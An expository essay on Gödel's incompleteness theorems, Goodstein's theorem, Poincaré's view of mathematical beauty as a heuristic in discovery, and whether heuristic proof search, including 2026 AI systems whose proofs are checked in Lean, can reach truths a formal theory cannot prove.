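# Heuristics, mathematical beauty and truths that a formal theory cannot prove

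## What does it mean for a true statement to be unprovable?

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic can prove every truth about the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on). Besides writing proofs, mathematicians guess, test cases by computer, argue from probability, prefer beautiful ideas to ugly ones, and sometimes adopt new axioms. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré thought the sense of beauty played a leading part in discovery. Whether such methods can reach the truths that a theory cannot prove depends first on what "unprovable" means, which is easy to misunderstand.

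### Proof and truth

A *formal theory* is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that a program can check whether any text is a proof. A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. The theory proves a statement if some proof ends with it, and refutes a statement if it proves the statement's negation.

Two theories come up often. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) points out that PA could serve as a foundation for finite mathematics, because numbers can encode graphs and other finite objects. ZFC, the standard set of axioms for set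 theory, is much stronger, and almost all mathematics can be formalized in it.

Checking a proof is mechanical, but the check covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what readers take it to mean. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built an example from Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In the proof language Lean 4, he replaced the equation with the condition that the sum of the two primes minus the even number is 0, using a subtraction that returns 0 whenever the true result is negative. The primes 3 and 3 then met the condition for every even number from 6 upwards. All six checking programs accepted the proof, although 6 is the only one of the 999,998 even numbers in his audit that equals 3 + 3.

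*Truth* is a different matter from proof. "Every number has property P" is true if 0 has it, 1 has it, 2 has it, and so on without exception. No axioms appear in that definition, which is why truth and provability can come apart. (Intuitionists, who tie mathematical truth to the possibility of proof, reject this picture. Gödel's theorems still hold for the formal theories they use.)

A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, and *sound* if it proves only true statements. A sound theory must be consistent, since a statement and its negation can't both be true, but a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. Oberhoff (2019), in *Incompleteness Ex Machina*, compares such a theory to a government that denies a reactor fire. The denial is a lie, but it doesn't contradict anything else the government has announced. A statement is *independent* of a theory if the theory neither proves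 nor refutes it.

### The two incompleteness theorems

The modern form of the first incompleteness theorem is that if a formal theory T is consistent and proves certain basic facts about addition and multiplication, then some statement in the language of T is independent of T.

The second incompleteness theorem concerns one statement in particular. Texts can be coded as numbers, so "no text is a proof of 0 = 1 in T" turns into a claim about numbers, and that claim expresses the consistency of T. If T is a consistent formal theory that includes PA, then T does not prove it. (Rather less than PA would do.)

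All the conditions are necessary. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is consistent and proves or disproves every statement in its language. A theory that takes every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom also leaves no statement undecided, but no program can recognise its axioms, so it isn't a formal theory in the sense above. An inconsistent theory leaves no statement undecided either, because it proves every statement and its negation.

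### A proof by way of the halting problem

The quickest proof of the first theorem, for sound theories, uses computer programs. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops or runs forever.

Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any program halts on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program A and uses H to check whether A halts when run on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. H is wrong about D in either case, so no such H can exist.

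Next take a sound theory T that can express facts about programs, and suppose that T settles every claim of the form "program p never halts". (Count a program together with its input as one program.) The following procedure would then decide halting:

1. Go through all possible texts in order, shortest first.
2. Check whether each text is a proof in T of "p never halts" or of "p halts".
3. On finding such a proof, stop and give its conclusion as the answer.

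If T settled whether each program halts, a search through T's proofs would always find an answer, and the answer would be right because T is sound. But Turing showed that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. So for some program p, T proves neither "p never halts" nor "p halts".

We can also work out which of the two statements is true. If p halted after, say, 5,000 steps, a list of those steps would give a proof in T that p halts, provided T includes enough arithmetic to follow a finite computation. T has no such proof, so p never halts. "Program p never halts" is therefore a true statement that T does not prove.

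Oberhoff argues that Gödel's real work was showing that statements about computation can be expressed using only numbers, addition and multiplication. He did this about five years before anyone had defined a model of a computer.

### The Gödel sentence

The halting argument shows that an unprovable truth exists without identifying one, but a small change to the argument produces a specific example. Let P be a program that takes the text of a program A and searches for a proof in T of "A, run on its own text, never halts". P halts if it finds one and otherwise keeps searching. Let G be the statement "P, run on its own text, never halts". When P runs on its own text, it searches for a proof of G, so it halts exactly when T proves G. G is therefore true exactly when T does not prove it. Gödel's own sentence, a statement about numbers, is also equivalent to its own unprovability in T.

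Suppose T proved G. Then P would find the proof and halt, and T could prove that P halts by writing out the run. T would prove both G and its negation. So if T is consistent, it has no proof of G, P searches forever, and G is true.

This reasoning shows that if T is consistent, then G is true. Someone who knows that T is consistent can therefore know G, but the argument doesn't show that T is consistent. Without separate grounds for believing that it is, we can only hope that G is true. Some philosophers have nonetheless concluded that the theorem doesn't limit human minds.

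The second incompleteness theorem follows from the same conditional. The proof that G holds if T is consistent is elementary enough to formalise inside T. If T also proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove G, which no consistent T does.

A sound theory can't refute G, since G is true. A theory that is consistent but not sound might prove "P halts" although P runs forever. It would also prove, for each number n, that P is still running at step n, without ever contradicting itself. One example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but the new theory is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof in PA of PA's own consistency. Gödel ruled out such cases by assuming more than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence, equivalent to "for every proof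 of this sentence there is a shorter refutation", which a consistent theory can neither prove nor refute.

### Unprovable in which theory?

Every arithmetical truth can be proved in some theory, so "unprovable" is short for "unprovable in T". A claim of unprovability is incomplete unless it names the theory. If we add G to T as an axiom, the enlarged theory proves G in one line. But the enlarged theory has its own Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove, and adding that one as an axiom produces another theory with the same limitation.

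PA can't prove its own consistency, for example, but ZFC can prove that PA is consistent. So can a theory that Gerhard Gentzen used in 1936, which combines very weak arithmetic with induction along the *ordinals*. The ordinals continue the count past the finite numbers. The first one after 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, followed by ω + 1 and, much later, ω² and ω^ω. Gentzen needed the ordinals up to ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. ZFC can't prove its own consistency either. Its consistency can be proved by adding an axiom that a very large kind of infinite set exists, but this proof gives mathematicians reason to believe ZFC is consistent only if they have reason to accept the axiom.

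G and consistency statements can look contrived, and an old complaint is that incompleteness rests on a linguistic trick. In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, Calude and Jürgensen reply that incompleteness is pervasive, concluding that the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to zero as n grows. This can't be right for grammatical sentences, because putting "0 = 0 or" in front of any sentence produces a provable one. This padding adds only a few symbols, and the number of sentences grows at most exponentially with length, so the share of sentences that are padded does not shrink to zero. A better reply to the complaint is a piece of ordinary mathematics that PA can't prove.

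Goodstein's theorem is one. To write a number in hereditary base 2, write it as a sum of powers of 2, then do the same to the exponents, and to their exponents, until no number larger than 2 is left. Other bases work the same way: 100 in hereditary base 3 is 3^(3+1) + 2·3² + 1. A Goodstein sequence starts from any number in base 2. At each step, change every occurrence of the base to the next number up, then subtract 1. Starting from 3:

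| Base | Term | Written in that base | After raising the base | After subtracting 1 | Matching ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | | | 0 |

If the sequence starts from 4, the first step turns 4 = 2² into 3³ − 1 = 26, which is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2. The next step gives 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41, followed by 60, 83 and 109. The sequence eventually reaches 0, but only after about 6.9 × 10^121,210,694 steps.

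Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. Replacing the base by ω wherever it occurs turns each term into an ordinal, shown in the last column of the table. Raising the base leaves this ordinal unchanged, because ω stands in for the base whatever its size, and subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. Ordinals can't decrease forever, so the sequence must end. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove this general theorem. PA does prove it for each single starting number, since the run is finite and can be checked step by step in PA.

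Goodstein nearly had the unprovability result himself. According to *Goodstein revisited* (Rathjen, 2014), his first draft claimed it. The referee, Paul Bernays, objected that Goodstein's version concerned all descending sequences of ordinals, which the language of PA can't express, and Goodstein deleted the passage. Restricting the claim to sequences that simple programs generate would have saved it.

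The Paris–Harrington theorem of 1977 concerns a strengthened form of the finite Ramsey theorem. The finite Ramsey theorem guarantees that, for any chosen size, if N is large enough and every pair of numbers from 1 to N is coloured red or blue, some subset of that size has all its pairs in one colour. The same holds for triples, larger groups and more colours. The strengthened form also requires the subset to have at least as many members as its smallest element, as {3, 7, 12} does and {5, 8, 9} does not. A large enough N still exists in every case, and ZFC proves this. Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington showed that PA does not prove it, because within PA the strengthened statement implies that PA is consistent.

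Textbooks often present this as the first natural example of incompleteness in PA, found after a long search. Kripke (2021), in *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic*, instead credits Gentzen, who had shown by 1943 that PA can't prove induction up to ε₀. Kripke also doubts that there was much of a search.

### Claims that one counterexample would refute

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check any given even number by trying all pairs of smaller primes. We call a claim that every number passes a computable test *refutable-if-false* (logicians write Π₁), because if it is false, a single counterexample is enough to refute it. "Program p never halts" has this form, since the test for each n is whether p is still running at step n. G and the statement that PA is consistent also have this form.

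If one of these statements is independent of PA, it must be true. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, for example, it would have a counterexample, and PA could refute the conjecture by checking that counterexample through calculation. So if PA can't refute the conjecture, there is no counterexample and the conjecture is true. A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA would therefore also prove the conjecture, by means that go beyond PA.

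Nobody has done this, and the conjecture is still unproved. Computers have checked it up to 4 × 10^18. 新智元's *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破！* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This result is weaker than Goldbach's conjecture, which would imply it because a prime has exactly one prime factor.

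The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. Unlike with Goldbach's conjecture, no single number could refute it. If it is false, there is a last pair, but no finite search could establish that a given pair is the last, because the next may lie further on. Nor can any finite list of pairs confirm the conjecture. Its independence from PA would leave its truth open, since the argument about Goldbach's conjecture needed a counterexample that PA could check. Goodstein's theorem is also not in the refutable-if-false class, because a sequence that never reached 0 would look at every stage like one that hadn't reached it yet.

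Progress on twin primes has come from proving weaker statements. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and a year later a collaboration that included Terence Tao lowered the bound to 246. *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026) is an interview with the statistician Weijie Su, who used GPT-6 Astra to lower it to 186. Su said that the methods behind these bounds face a structural obstacle before they reach 2, and that finer calculation won't remove it.

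### What it would take to reach such a truth

A *heuristic* is a rule or feeling that guides search or belief without guaranteeing a correct result. An *aesthetic judgement* is a verdict, made without a stated rule, that a mathematical idea is beautiful, elegant or natural, and it can serve as a heuristic. Whether heuristics can lead us to truths that a theory can't prove depends on what we use them for.

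Heuristics can guide the search for a proof in PA by suggesting which lemma to try next, but no heuristic will find a proof of Goodstein's theorem in PA, because none exists. Heuristics can also support belief in a statement without proving it. The checked cases of Goldbach's conjecture give people some reason to believe it, and would still do so if the conjecture turned out to be independent of PA. Heuristics may also help in choosing axioms, as when a set theorist finds one candidate more natural than its rival. A new axiom changes which statements are provable. For example, Goodstein's theorem becomes provable when induction up to ε₀ is added to PA.

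"Reach" is just as ambiguous. In the weakest sense, it means stating a truth by luck. A coin toss will get the consistency of PA right half the time, and a program that prints every sentence of arithmetic prints all the truths along with all the falsehoods. Being reliably right is harder because it requires a method whose verdicts are correct, or nearly always correct, across a whole class of statements, and a single success is poor evidence of that. Some philosophers think knowing a truth requires nothing more than reliability. Others think the knower must also be able to give reasons for the particular statement, and on their view a person with excellent hunches about programs might still not know that a given one never halts. Someone who has followed the ordinal argument does know Goodstein's theorem, provided they have good reason to trust its use of ordinals.

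## What did Poincaré say the sense of beauty does?

In "Mathematical Creation" (*L'Invention Mathématique*), a 1908 lecture to psychologists in Paris, Poincaré described how he thought mathematicians come by new ideas. He held that the sense of beauty plays a central part by selecting ideas worth examining, which the mathematician must then verify. He didn't claim that beautiful mathematics is likely to be true. He died in 1912, nineteen years before Gödel published his incompleteness theorem, so he never considered truths that a given theory can't prove. The lecture is still relevant here because it is an unusually detailed description, by a leading mathematician, of a heuristic at work.

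### Invention as choice

Poincaré said that anyone can combine known mathematical objects in new ways, but that nearly all the results are of no interest. A lifetime would be too short to examine every possible combination (their number is finite in the French text but infinite in the English translation), so inventing means choosing. The facts worth choosing are those that lead to a general law through their analogy with other facts. The most fruitful combinations often join ideas from distant fields, although most combinations of that kind are useless too.

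Poincaré added that most useless combinations never occur to the inventor, so "choosing" is not quite the right word, since it suggests a shopper looking through samples one by one. He compared the inventor to an examiner who questions only candidates who have passed an earlier examination. In most of the lecture, he tried to explain how this first selection happens.

### Four episodes

Poincaré took his evidence from his own work around 1880 on what he called Fuchsian functions. These functions keep the same value when certain transformations act on their variable, much as sine does when we add 2π to its variable.

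For two weeks he spent an hour or two a day trying to prove that no such functions exist. One evening he drank black coffee and couldn't sleep. He felt ideas colliding until pairs of them locked together, and by morning he had established that one class of these functions does exist. He thought over-excitement had let him partly see his own unconscious at work, and he said that such nights were frequent. The episode also shows that conscious effort can be useful even when it aims at a false conclusion. He then looked for a way to write the functions as a quotient of two series, working deliberately rather than by inspiration and guided by an analogy with functions he already knew.

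He then left Caen for a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were those of non-Euclidean geometry (here, the geometry in which a line has more than one parallel through a given point). He went on with a conversation, feeling perfectly certain, and checked the idea only after returning to Caen. This is his best evidence for unconscious work, since nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to lead up to the idea.

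Back in Caen, Poincaré worked on some questions in arithmetic, got nowhere and went to the seaside in disgust. Walking on a bluff, he realised just as suddenly that the transformations of certain quadratic expressions in three variables, such as x² + y² − z², were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He hadn't suspected that the arithmetic was connected to his earlier research, so the episode supports his view that good combinations often join distant fields.

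Poincaré saw from the new result that there were more Fuchsian functions than he had known. He set out to construct them all and overcame every difficulty except one. He then went to Mont-Valérien, outside Paris, for military service, and one day in the street the solution came to him. In this case he had already found the obstacle through conscious work, and he thought his unconscious had carried on from there.

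### The sieve

The ideas that came to Poincaré suddenly were mostly good, as if something had already sorted them. His French phrase is "premier triage", a first sorting, but the English translation has "first impression", which loses the idea of sorting. One possible explanation was that the unconscious has better judgement than the conscious mind and forms only promising combinations, but he said he would hate to accept that. He preferred to suppose that the unconscious forms great numbers of combinations blindly and that only a few of them become conscious.

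Of all the stimuli that reach our senses, we usually notice the most intense. Poincaré supposed that unconscious ideas likewise become conscious when they affect our emotions strongly enough, and he counted the feeling of mathematical beauty as a real emotion. This feeling is his "delicate sieve". The reasoning that connects it with good ideas runs as follows:

1. A combination of ideas is useful if it can teach us a mathematical law.
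2. A combination is beautiful if its parts fit together so well that the mind can take in the whole without effort while still seeing the details.
3. Seeing a well-ordered whole in this way lets us anticipate a law.
4. So the useful combinations are precisely the most beautiful ones.

Poincaré gave more detail on the third step in *The future of Mathematics* (1908). He followed the physicist Ernst Mach in valuing a result by the amount of thought it saves. If a proof is short and its parts are visible at a glance, a mathematician can quickly see what to change to solve a similar problem. A long calculation may give the right answer without helping to solve similar problems.

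These steps give some reason to think that beautiful combinations are useful. The word "precisely" also implies that useful combinations are beautiful, and Poincaré gave much less reason to believe that. An ugly calculation can reveal a law before mathematicians find an elegant explanation for it. Poincaré himself said that when a long calculation gives a simple result, mathematicians are not satisfied until they have shown that they could have foreseen its main features. A sieve that admitted only beautiful ideas would have excluded such a result.

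### Why conscious work comes first

Poincaré raised a difficulty with his own account. The unconscious can't form every possible combination, because there are too many. If it forms only a small share at random, it will probably miss the good one.

He answered by comparing ideas to the hooked atoms of the Greek philosopher Epicurus, a comparison he called rough. In his picture, ideas hang motionless on a wall when the mind is at rest. Conscious work takes some of them down and sets them moving. They keep moving after the mathematician stops working, and they collide with one another and with ideas still on the wall. Every new combination therefore contains at least one idea that the mathematician chose as relevant to the problem.

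Suppose a mathematician has 1,000 ideas, which form 499,500 possible pairs, and the solution is one of those pairs. If conscious work has set ten of the ideas moving, only 9,945 pairs, about 2% of the total, contain at least one of the ten. The search is much shorter, provided that the solution includes one of them. On this view, days of apparently wasted effort make the later inspiration possible.

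The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard (1945), in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field*, accepted most of this and compared the moving ideas to shot from a hunting cartridge. If the shot scatters too widely, aiming is pointless, and if it scatters too little, the hunter is likely to miss narrowly. He warned that a mathematician who thinks only in the expected direction will bring together ideas that are too much alike.

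### Useful ideas and true ones

Poincaré said that inspiration has to be followed by a second period of conscious work, above all to verify the result. The feeling of certainty had been right in the episodes he described, and he thought it was usually right. But he also said that it is often wrong (a few paragraphs later, "sometimes"), and that it is just as vivid when it is wrong. He had noticed this especially with ideas that came to him in bed, half asleep. If false ideas feel as certain as true ones, a mathematician can't use the strength of the feeling to decide which ones to discard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henri Poincaré* (2013), he discovered a mistake in his own prize-winning work of 1889 at the last moment, after questions from another mathematician, and rushed to correct it.

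Poincaré also observed that when a sudden idea turns out to be false, mathematicians almost always notice that it would have satisfied their taste for elegance if it had been true. He offered this as support for the sieve. It is reasonable support, because a sieve that selected for apparent elegance would let such ideas through, while one that tested for truth would have stopped them. These false ideas are also evidence that beauty doesn't guarantee truth.

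Beautiful ideas might still be more likely to be true, since most of Poincaré's inspirations turned out to be right. To show that, we would need to know how often inelegant ideas are right too.

Seymour Papert (1978), in *The Mathematical Unconscious*, read the lecture the same way. On his reading, the unconscious can't rigorously check whether an idea is correct, so it passes on beautiful ideas that may be false, and the conscious mind has to examine them. He compared the gatekeeper between the two to the censor in Freud's psychology.

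Papert also described experiments at MIT in which people without mathematical training thought aloud while trying to prove that √2 is irrational, meaning that it is not a ratio of whole numbers. They started by supposing that √2 = p/q and tried one rearrangement after another, apparently without knowing where this would lead. Eventually they squared both sides and reached p² = 2q². Everyone who had become properly involved showed excitement at this equation, including people who then got no further, and they rarely looked back at earlier equations.

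The equation p² = 2q² is the key to the proof. It makes p² even, so p is even and we can write p = 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r² and q is even too. But we could have chosen p and q to have no common factor, so the supposition that √2 = p/q was false.

No positive whole numbers satisfy p² = 2q², so the equation that people enjoyed is false for every p and q they could have had in mind. It is useful because it leads to a contradiction. The experiment is only suggestive, because Papert reported no counts, the participants were working consciously, and some of them had only wanted to get rid of the square root sign. But it shows how a feeling can lead someone to the right step in a proof even when the statement at that step is false.

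In *Poincaré’s Aesthetics of Science* (2016), the philosopher Milena Ivanova found no direct link between beauty and truth in Poincaré's writings on science. On her reading, he took beauty to consist of simplicity and unity, and thought scientists should aim for both because they help us understand how phenomena are related. He doubted that nature is simple. He preferred Euclidean geometry as the most convenient description of space but did not call it the true one. Ivanova contrasts him with the physicist Paul Dirac, who thought a theory's great beauty was a reason for confidence in it, independent of its detailed successes.

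This reading needs some care in mathematics. A physicist may be able to choose between two geometries for convenience, but Goldbach's conjecture is true or false whatever anyone finds convenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Poincaré also identified objective reality with the harmony that mathematical laws express. But he meant relations that all thinking beings could recognise, which are very different from one person's feeling on the step of an omnibus. For mathematics, his remark about elegant mistakes is the better evidence that he distinguished beauty from truth.

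Poincaré had made a similar distinction in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics* (1905), where he called logic the instrument of demonstration and intuition the instrument of invention. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can check that each move is legal without understanding why the player chose it. Intuition supplies that understanding, but it can be wrong. Mathematicians once thought it obvious that every continuous curve has a tangent, but this is false. They also relied on Dirichlet's principle, an argument that assumed a quantity with a lower bound must reach a least value. But the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on never fall below 0, and none of them is the smallest.

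Poincaré made one exception, for the intuition of pure number that lies behind mathematical induction. He thought this intuition could not be wrong. It has nothing to do with elegance, and it justifies an axiom, whereas the sense of beauty only suggests what to try.

If PA can't prove a statement, mathematicians have to verify it by means outside PA, however elegant it seems and however certain they feel. The proof of Goodstein's theorem uses infinite ordinals to answer a question about finite numbers, the kind of combination of distant fields that Poincaré thought most fruitful. Good taste might well lead someone to that idea, but we know the theorem is true because of the proof.

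### The remark about machines

Poincaré said that no machine, however perfect, could do this work. A machine that followed fixed rules would produce masses of useless combinations. The rules for choosing well are so delicate that mathematicians feel them but can hardly state them, and he couldn't imagine a mechanical sieve that could apply them.

The conclusion doesn't follow. If nobody can state a rule, then nobody can write it into a program directly, but a program can also learn from examples which combinations to prefer. Moreover, Poincaré's own account makes much of the process mechanical. He has the unconscious forming combinations blindly, and Papert described it as a "combinatoric machine". That leaves only the sieve, and Poincaré's reason for thinking it beyond a machine is that he couldn't describe it. (Whether a better sieve would let a program get past Gödel's theorem is a separate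 question.)

### Seeing only what gets through

Poincaré called his own views "very hypothetical", with good reason. He was recalling events from more than a quarter of a century earlier. The four accounts mention suddenness, surprise and certainty, but not beauty, which he introduces afterwards to explain why good ideas reach consciousness. Mathematicians may also find an idea beautiful partly because it has just solved their problem.

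Introspection also varies from person to person. Hadamard had never watched his own ideas collide and knew of nobody else who had. Poincaré said that the unconscious never delivers the finished result of a long calculation, but Hadamard quoted Ferrol, a gifted mental calculator, who said answers came to him before he knew how he had obtained them.

Some explanations of sudden insight don't involve unconscious work. A break may rest the mind, or it may let the mathematician forget a bad approach. Hadamard accepted that this happens in some cases, but not at Coutances, where the idea came in under a second without any new effort. He also argued that both explanations make the earlier work useless or even harmful. This second argument is weak, because two weeks of work can teach someone a great deal about a problem and also leave them stuck on one approach. In that case, a break would remove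 only the obstacle, and they would keep what they had learned.

The hardest problem is that a mathematician never sees what the sieve rejects. Suppose the unconscious forms 1,000 combinations, 20 of them useful, and the sieve passes ten, eight of them useful. The mathematician sees a success rate of 80% and doesn't know that 12 useful ideas were lost. The result would look the same if only eight of the 1,000 combinations had been useful. Memoirs can't show which case is true, but experiments that also include ideas people find ugly might.

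Hadamard saw part of this problem. He criticised a survey of mathematicians for asking about their successes but not their failures, and he listed several discoveries that he had missed himself. He once noticed that the equation for the propagation of light keeps its form under certain transformations that combine space and time, but he remarked that these obviously had no physical meaning. They became the basis of Einstein's theory of relativity. That idea had reached his conscious mind, and he misjudged it. In other cases he overlooked immediate consequences of his own results, usually, he thought, because his attention was too narrow. We can't tell whether those ideas never formed or formed but failed to please him.

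Hadamard gave beauty a larger role than Poincaré had. He said his sense of beauty also warned him of errors, because a mistaken calculation didn't look as it should. That would make ugliness a sign of falsehood, at least for an expert working in a familiar field. He also thought beauty should guide the choice of problems. The Greeks studied the ellipse some two thousand years before Kepler needed it to describe the orbits of the planets. In 1913 Élie Cartan studied a class of transformations whose only appeal was aesthetic, and about fifteen years later physicists needed his ideas to understand electrons.

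Hadamard picked these examples with hindsight, and he didn't list beautiful subjects that proved fruitless. He also let readers decide whether the feeling that a question is worth pursuing should be called a feeling of beauty. If every such feeling counts, then beauty guides research by definition, which doesn't help anyone decide which feelings to trust.

How far we can trust mathematicians' sense of beauty may depend on where it comes from. Poincaré wrote in 1905 that mathematicians are "born, not made". Papert doubted this, arguing that schools do so little to develop a sense of mathematical beauty that its rarity can be explained without assuming it is inborn. If mathematicians acquire their taste from mathematics that has already worked, it should probably serve them best on similar problems and be less reliable for statements that the familiar axioms leave undecided.

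## Can a program that uses heuristics get past Gödel's theorem?

Poincaré doubted that any machine could pick out promising ideas as a mathematician does. Suppose he was wrong, and a program has learned to recognise them as well as he did. If the program uses this skill to search for proofs in a formal theory, it can prove only what follows from the theory's axioms. If it instead accepts statements as true based on the heuristic alone, Gödel's theorem applies to it too, provided that its verdicts are computable and never wrong.

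### Guiding the search for proofs

The axioms and rules of a theory fix its theorems. A program that goes through all texts in order, shortest first, will eventually find a proof of every theorem. A heuristic changes the order of the search, so it can bring a proof forward by billions of years. But it can't produce a proof that doesn't exist, such as one of Goodstein's theorem in PA. A heuristic can even lose theorems, since a program that discards every ugly line of attack will miss any theorem whose only proofs are ugly. (Alternating guided steps with steps of the exhaustive search avoids this, and roughly doubles the time at worst.)

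Guidance matters because exhaustive search is hopeless in practice. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^1,699 texts of 1,000 symbols, which is short for a formal proof. There is also no general rule for when to give up, because no computable function bounds the size of a statement's shortest proof (Pudlak, 1998, *The Lengths of Proofs*).

For any computable function f, a sound theory with enough arithmetic has a theorem of some length n with no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer. Suppose instead that every theorem of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. We could then find out whether a program p halts by counting the symbols in the statement "p halts", computing f of that number and checking every text up to that length. If p halts, the theory proves that it does, so we would find a proof. If we found none, p would run forever. This procedure would decide halting, which Turing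 showed to be impossible.

In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, which *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) quotes, Gödel asked how long the best possible machine would take to determine whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. If the time grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could completely replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, because we could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, it would make no sense to think further about the problem. Gödel thought such a machine was quite possible.

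Such a machine would imply that P = NP, which is roughly the claim that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and is still unproven either way. Buss argues that no such machine exists, because discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together. This premise comes from experience, and AI systems have since made some of that work much easier. But Gödel made an exception for setting up axioms in a footnote, and that exception would apply even to the fastest possible search.

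### Shorter proofs from stronger axioms

The choice of axioms also affects how long proofs are. One example is the sentence "PA has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex of symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. If PA had such a proof, the sentence would be false. PA could then refute it by exhibiting the proof, and would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the sentence is true, and any proof of it in PA has at least a googolplex of symbols. Such a proof exists, because PA can check all the shorter texts one by one. If we add the axiom that PA is consistent, the reasoning above becomes a proof short enough to write down.

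Gödel stated a general result of this kind, the speed-up theorem, in 1936. It concerns a sequence of theories that starts with PA. Second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. Each theory after PA has proofs of some statements that are so much shorter than the previous theory's proofs that no computable function of the new length bounds the old one. Gödel measured length in steps and never published a proof. Others proved the theorem for length in symbols, and *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's version.

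Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that almost any new axiom has this effect. Pudlak reproduces their very short proof. Let T be a formal theory with enough arithmetic, and let A be a statement that T doesn't prove. Suppose a computable function bounded the length of proofs in T in terms of the length of proofs in T + A.

1. For any statement B, T + A has a short proof of "A or B", because A is an axiom.
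2. So if T proves "A or B" at all, it has a proof within a length that we can compute. Checking every text up to that length would show whether T proves it.
3. T proves "A or B" exactly when T + "not A" proves B.
4. We could therefore decide, for every B, whether T + "not A" proves it. No program can do that for a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, so there is no such function.

The statements in this proof are artificial. Harvey Friedman found a more natural example, which concerns trees (diagrams that branch out from a root). If a sequence of trees is long enough, and the kth tree has at most k + 10 nodes, then some tree in the sequence fits inside a later one. PA proves that a sufficient length exists, but its shortest proof has at least 2^(2^(2^…)) symbols, where the tower contains 1,000 twos. The theorem has a short proof in second-order arithmetic. A program searching in PA could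 not write out the PA proof, however good its heuristics, so in practice it can no more prove this theorem than it can prove Goodstein's.

The same might be true of P ≠ NP, a famous open problem. Pudlak remarks that even if someone showed that standard set theory has no feasible proof of it, adding the axiom that set theory is consistent could change that completely.

### Proofs that AI systems found in 2026

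AI systems now do this kind of guided search on research problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes OpenAI's description of how the model solved them. The model first found the arguments, using computation that would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's prices for an existing model. People then prepared manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised each argument in Lean only after that. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results from an internal model, also with Lean proofs.

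Lean's core, called the kernel, checks every formal proof. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search". A language model may have reached an argument by analogy, trial and error or something like a sense of beauty, but the kernel checks only whether the finished text is a proof.

The theorems are therefore all provable in Lean's own theory. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved that Lean and a certain extension of ZFC prove exactly the same statements about numbers and sets of numbers. The extension adds an axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC, if consistent, can't prove that even one exists. Lean can therefore prove that ZFC is consistent. This extra strength comes from Lean's axioms, not from how anyone searches for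 proofs. If the extended theory is consistent, that is a truth Lean can't prove.

Heuristics have made formalising proofs much faster. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow. He used a rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and assumed that a research page takes 20 times as long. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours.

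Code that passes the kernel's check may not prove the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that, of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state that theorem. In one of these papers, on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, the main theorem in the code is only a corollary in the paper. A faulty kernel would be a worse problem, because it could accept a text that isn't a proof, and Xena mentions that Lean has had a bug of this kind. Such a bug wouldn't get a program past Gödel's theorem, because the program would be accepting statements without good grounds.

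### Explanations in place of proofs

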